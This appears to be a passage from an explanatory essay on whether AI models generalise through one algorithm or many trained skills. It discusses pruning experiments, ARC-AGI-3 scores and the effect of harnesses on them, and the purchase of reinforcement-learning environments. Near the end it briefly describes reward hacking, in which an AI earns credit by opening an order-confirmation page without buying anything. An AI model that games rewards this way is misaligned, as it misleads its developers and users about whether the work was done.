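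When the networks were trained on all five tasks, 27 out of 40 learned the combined one within 2 billion examples, most of them within 200 million. None of the 40 learned it within 2 billion examples when trained on the combined task alone.

The combined task is hard to learn directly because partial progress doesn't improve accuracy. A network that has correctly counted the 1s in fifteen positions can still do no better than chance, since the sixteenth decides the answer. The network learns from the simple tasks how to get an answer for each group of four positions, and then it only has to combine four answers.

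In this case, a developer who trained only the skill she wanted would get no return. That may help explain why the best AI systems at programming also know about Roman history and home cooking. But the result doesn't require one general algorithm. The network learned five skills, one of which depended on the other four, and that is consistent with the distributed model. Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and point out that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a broad collection of text.

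They also tried to separate skills after a network had learned them. If each skill had its own neurons, engineers could keep the neurons for programming and delete the rest. The researchers tried this on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta. They estimated how much each part contributed to predicting Python code and removed the parts that seemed to matter least. The predictions quickly got worse, though some further training on Python repaired the damage. After enough of that training, models that had lost randomly chosen parts did about as well as models that had lost the parts estimated to matter least.

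Python skill therefore doesn't seem to have its own set of neurons. This is weaker evidence for a single algorithm than it may seem, because many separate skills can share the same neurons. In the odd-or-even networks, two groups of tasks often shared neurons at first. After further training on one group, with a penalty for using many neurons, the network could still do those tasks but had lost the ability to do the others. Skills that shared neurons could therefore be separated, at least in this small example.

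Michaud and colleagues end by asking whether models are general because they have learned many specialised circuits or because they use one unified algorithm. It should be possible to build a narrow system as good as a general one by copying the right circuits if there are many, but this might be very difficult if there is one algorithm. Their experiments don't show which is true, partly because they never tested whether the reduced language models had lost their other skills.

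### Games without instructions

These experiments all date from 2025, and the largest model in them had 32 billion parameters. More recent but less controlled evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released in March 2026. If an AI has only the skills that its developers trained separately, it should fail at tasks unlike those it was trained on.

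*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test made up of small puzzle games on a grid of coloured squares. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and each has several levels that build on one another. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished it on their first encounter.

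An AI's score on a level depends on how many moves it takes compared with a fairly good human player:

level score = (human moves / AI moves)<sup>2</sup>

An AI that takes twice as many moves as the human gets 25%. Later levels count for more, and an AI gets no credit for a level it doesn't finish.

In March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.5%. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

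Squaring doesn't explain this rise, although it can exaggerate a difference in efficiency. The testers stop an AI after it has used about five times as many moves as a human, so any level it finishes earns at least about 4%. Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, so it finished at most about an eighth of the levels, with later levels weighted more heavily. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels finished, so under the same rules Astra must have finished at least 62.7% of the levels by that weighting.

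### Why the same model also scored 99.9%

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for Astra because the foundation tested it with two harnesses, the software that controls what a model remembers and which tools it can use. The standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories instead of discarding the oldest parts. Astra scored 99.9% with this harness.

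The neural network was the same in both tests, so the extra 37 points didn't come from further training. Poor memory was limiting an ability the network already had. With the OpenAI features, Astra scored 96.7% even at its lowest reasoning setting, well above its best result without them. In one set of runs with those features, it also used fewer moves than the typical human player on 96% of levels.

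The 99.9% is good evidence of how much Astra can do, but a poor measure of progress since March, because the earlier models didn't have the same help. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that similar settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 13.3% to 38.3% on the easier public games. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on those games. Some of the rise on the standard harness may therefore come from models that write better notes. ARC Prize noticed that Astra's notes were unusually precise and used a compact code for positions, rules and plans.

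These features contain no hints about the games, unlike a harness designed for particular games. One such harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but the model scored 0% on another game with or without it. The harness's designers had supplied much of the intelligence behind the 97.1% score.

In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own programs. In a maze with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find its way, then added one for fighting and another to predict where the guards would walk. Hanson could point out that Astra needed a different tool for each problem, though Byrnes could reply that it built those tools itself.

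### Could targeted training explain the rise?

A laboratory that wants a high score can have an AI invent thousands of similar games and then practise on them. The foundation suspects that something like this happened with the first two versions of ARC-AGI, whether or not the companies intended it. While solving one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched numbers to the colours ARC-AGI uses, although nobody had told it which test it was taking. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that success after this kind of practice shows skill, not intelligence.

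The foundation made it harder to train an AI specifically for ARC-AGI-3. It published only 25 games and keeps 110 private, with rules that overlap little with the public ones. It also checked that the games differed enough from one another. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as separate programs for each. Memorising the public games would therefore help an AI little on the private ones that produced Astra's score.

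But the same method of investigation can work in two games that need different solutions. A player can press each key once, see which squares move, and look for what changes when a level ends. An AI could learn this method from thousands of invented games and use it throughout the private set, yet be no better at finding out why a water pump has failed. ARC Prize's analysis of Astra does not address whether OpenAI trained it on similar games.

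TNW gives one reason to suspect the gain was narrow. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks. Astra did better than Sol on some kinds of long office work but worse on banking support and scientific programming. A large improvement in a general algorithm should have raised most of these scores. However, the index may not measure how well a model learns something new, and the firm replaced it the next day with a harder version.

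The rise to 62.7% probably didn't come from memorising particular games. Practice on games of this type could explain a large part of it, but we can't tell how much from the scores alone. Even if it does, the practice must have transferred to private games with new rules, which is much more transfer than Cheng and colleagues found in smaller models on the original ARC-AGI puzzles. ARC Prize calls the result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but does not claim that Astra is AGI, since the games have fixed rules and definite endings that real work often lacks.

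### Buying practice one field at a time

AI companies also pay for practice by buying reinforcement-learning environments, simulated settings where an AI can attempt a task many times while software checks the results. The research firm SemiAnalysis counts more than 35 companies that sell them. Some sellers copy websites such as DoorDash, often for about $20,000 each, and OpenAI bought hundreds of these copies to train ChatGPT Agent. Barber and Denain, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. That would buy 50,000 website copies at $20,000 each, though more complicated environments may cost far more.

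One reading is that these companies have to buy skills one by one. A person who has ordered dinner on one website can use another without a lesson. An AI that needs a copy of each website hasn't learned what the person learned. *ARC-AGI-3* similarly argues that reasoning models can automate a field if they already know enough about it and software can check their answers exactly. Since somebody has to pay for the knowledge and the checks, the foundation expects automation to spread first to the fields where that investment is profitable. This description fits Hanson's view.

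The foundation overstates the difference between these models and people when it says that people's reasoning is not limited by what they know about a field. Chess lessons and memory exercises don't make people noticeably better at unrelated reasoning, and a brilliant lawyer can't diagnose a rare disease without studying medicine.

On the other reading, the tasks in these environments are practice from which a model learns general skills. Barber and Denain quote Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who says that models trained on many checkable tasks develop strategies resembling reasoning without anyone teaching them directly. Dataconomy (2025) reports that he was "bullish on environments" and had invested in Prime Intellect, a company in this business. IEEE Spectrum similarly describes environments as classrooms for AI. Huan and colleagues' experiment gives this reading some support,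 because rewarding correct mathematics also improved programming.

The spending is consistent with both readings. A company that wants to sell a reliable shopping assistant this year has good reason to buy copies of shopping websites, even if a general learner would eventually manage without them. A company that wants to teach general problem-solving would buy as many different environments as it could afford.

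Practice in an environment may not even transfer to the real version of the same task. In Dataconomy's report, Ross Taylor, a former AI research lead at Meta, warned of reward hacking, in which an AI finds a loophole that earns the reward without doing the job. If a copy of an online shop counts an order as complete when the AI opens the confirmation page directly, the AI may learn to do that and then fail to buy anything from a real shop.

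Cheng and colleagues trained two models on all six Guru fields and gave them two tests from outside those fields, which provides some evidence on whether broad practice helps with new tasks. The larger model scored 34.3% on one test, compared with 28.8% for its best rival, and nearly tied on the other. On both tests, the smaller model scored slightly below a rival with narrower training. Six fields may be too few to show an effect, and the rival models differed in more than the number of fields they were trained on.

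A better experiment would measure how much practice an AI needs in a new field after training in others. Suppose a model needs 10,000 attempts to learn to complete customs forms reliably. Researchers could first train copies of it on 10, 100 and 1,000 unrelated environments, giving each copy the same total number of attempts, and then teach every copy to complete the forms. If the copies needed 5,000, 2,000 and 500 attempts respectively, training on more environments would have made the model faster at learning a new task. If every copy still needed about 10,000, the training would have added separate skills without making the model faster at learning new ones.

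The new field would have to be one that was barely covered in the text the model was trained on. Otherwise, the practice might only bring out what the model had already learned, as seems to have happened in mathematics. The final test should also use the real customs system, in case the copies had learned to exploit loopholes in a simulated one. The result might fall between the two readings. If the number of attempts dropped to 2,000 after the first hundred environments and then stayed there, the model would have picked up a few broadly useful habits, such as checking its work, but the company would still have to pay to train it on the rest of each new field.
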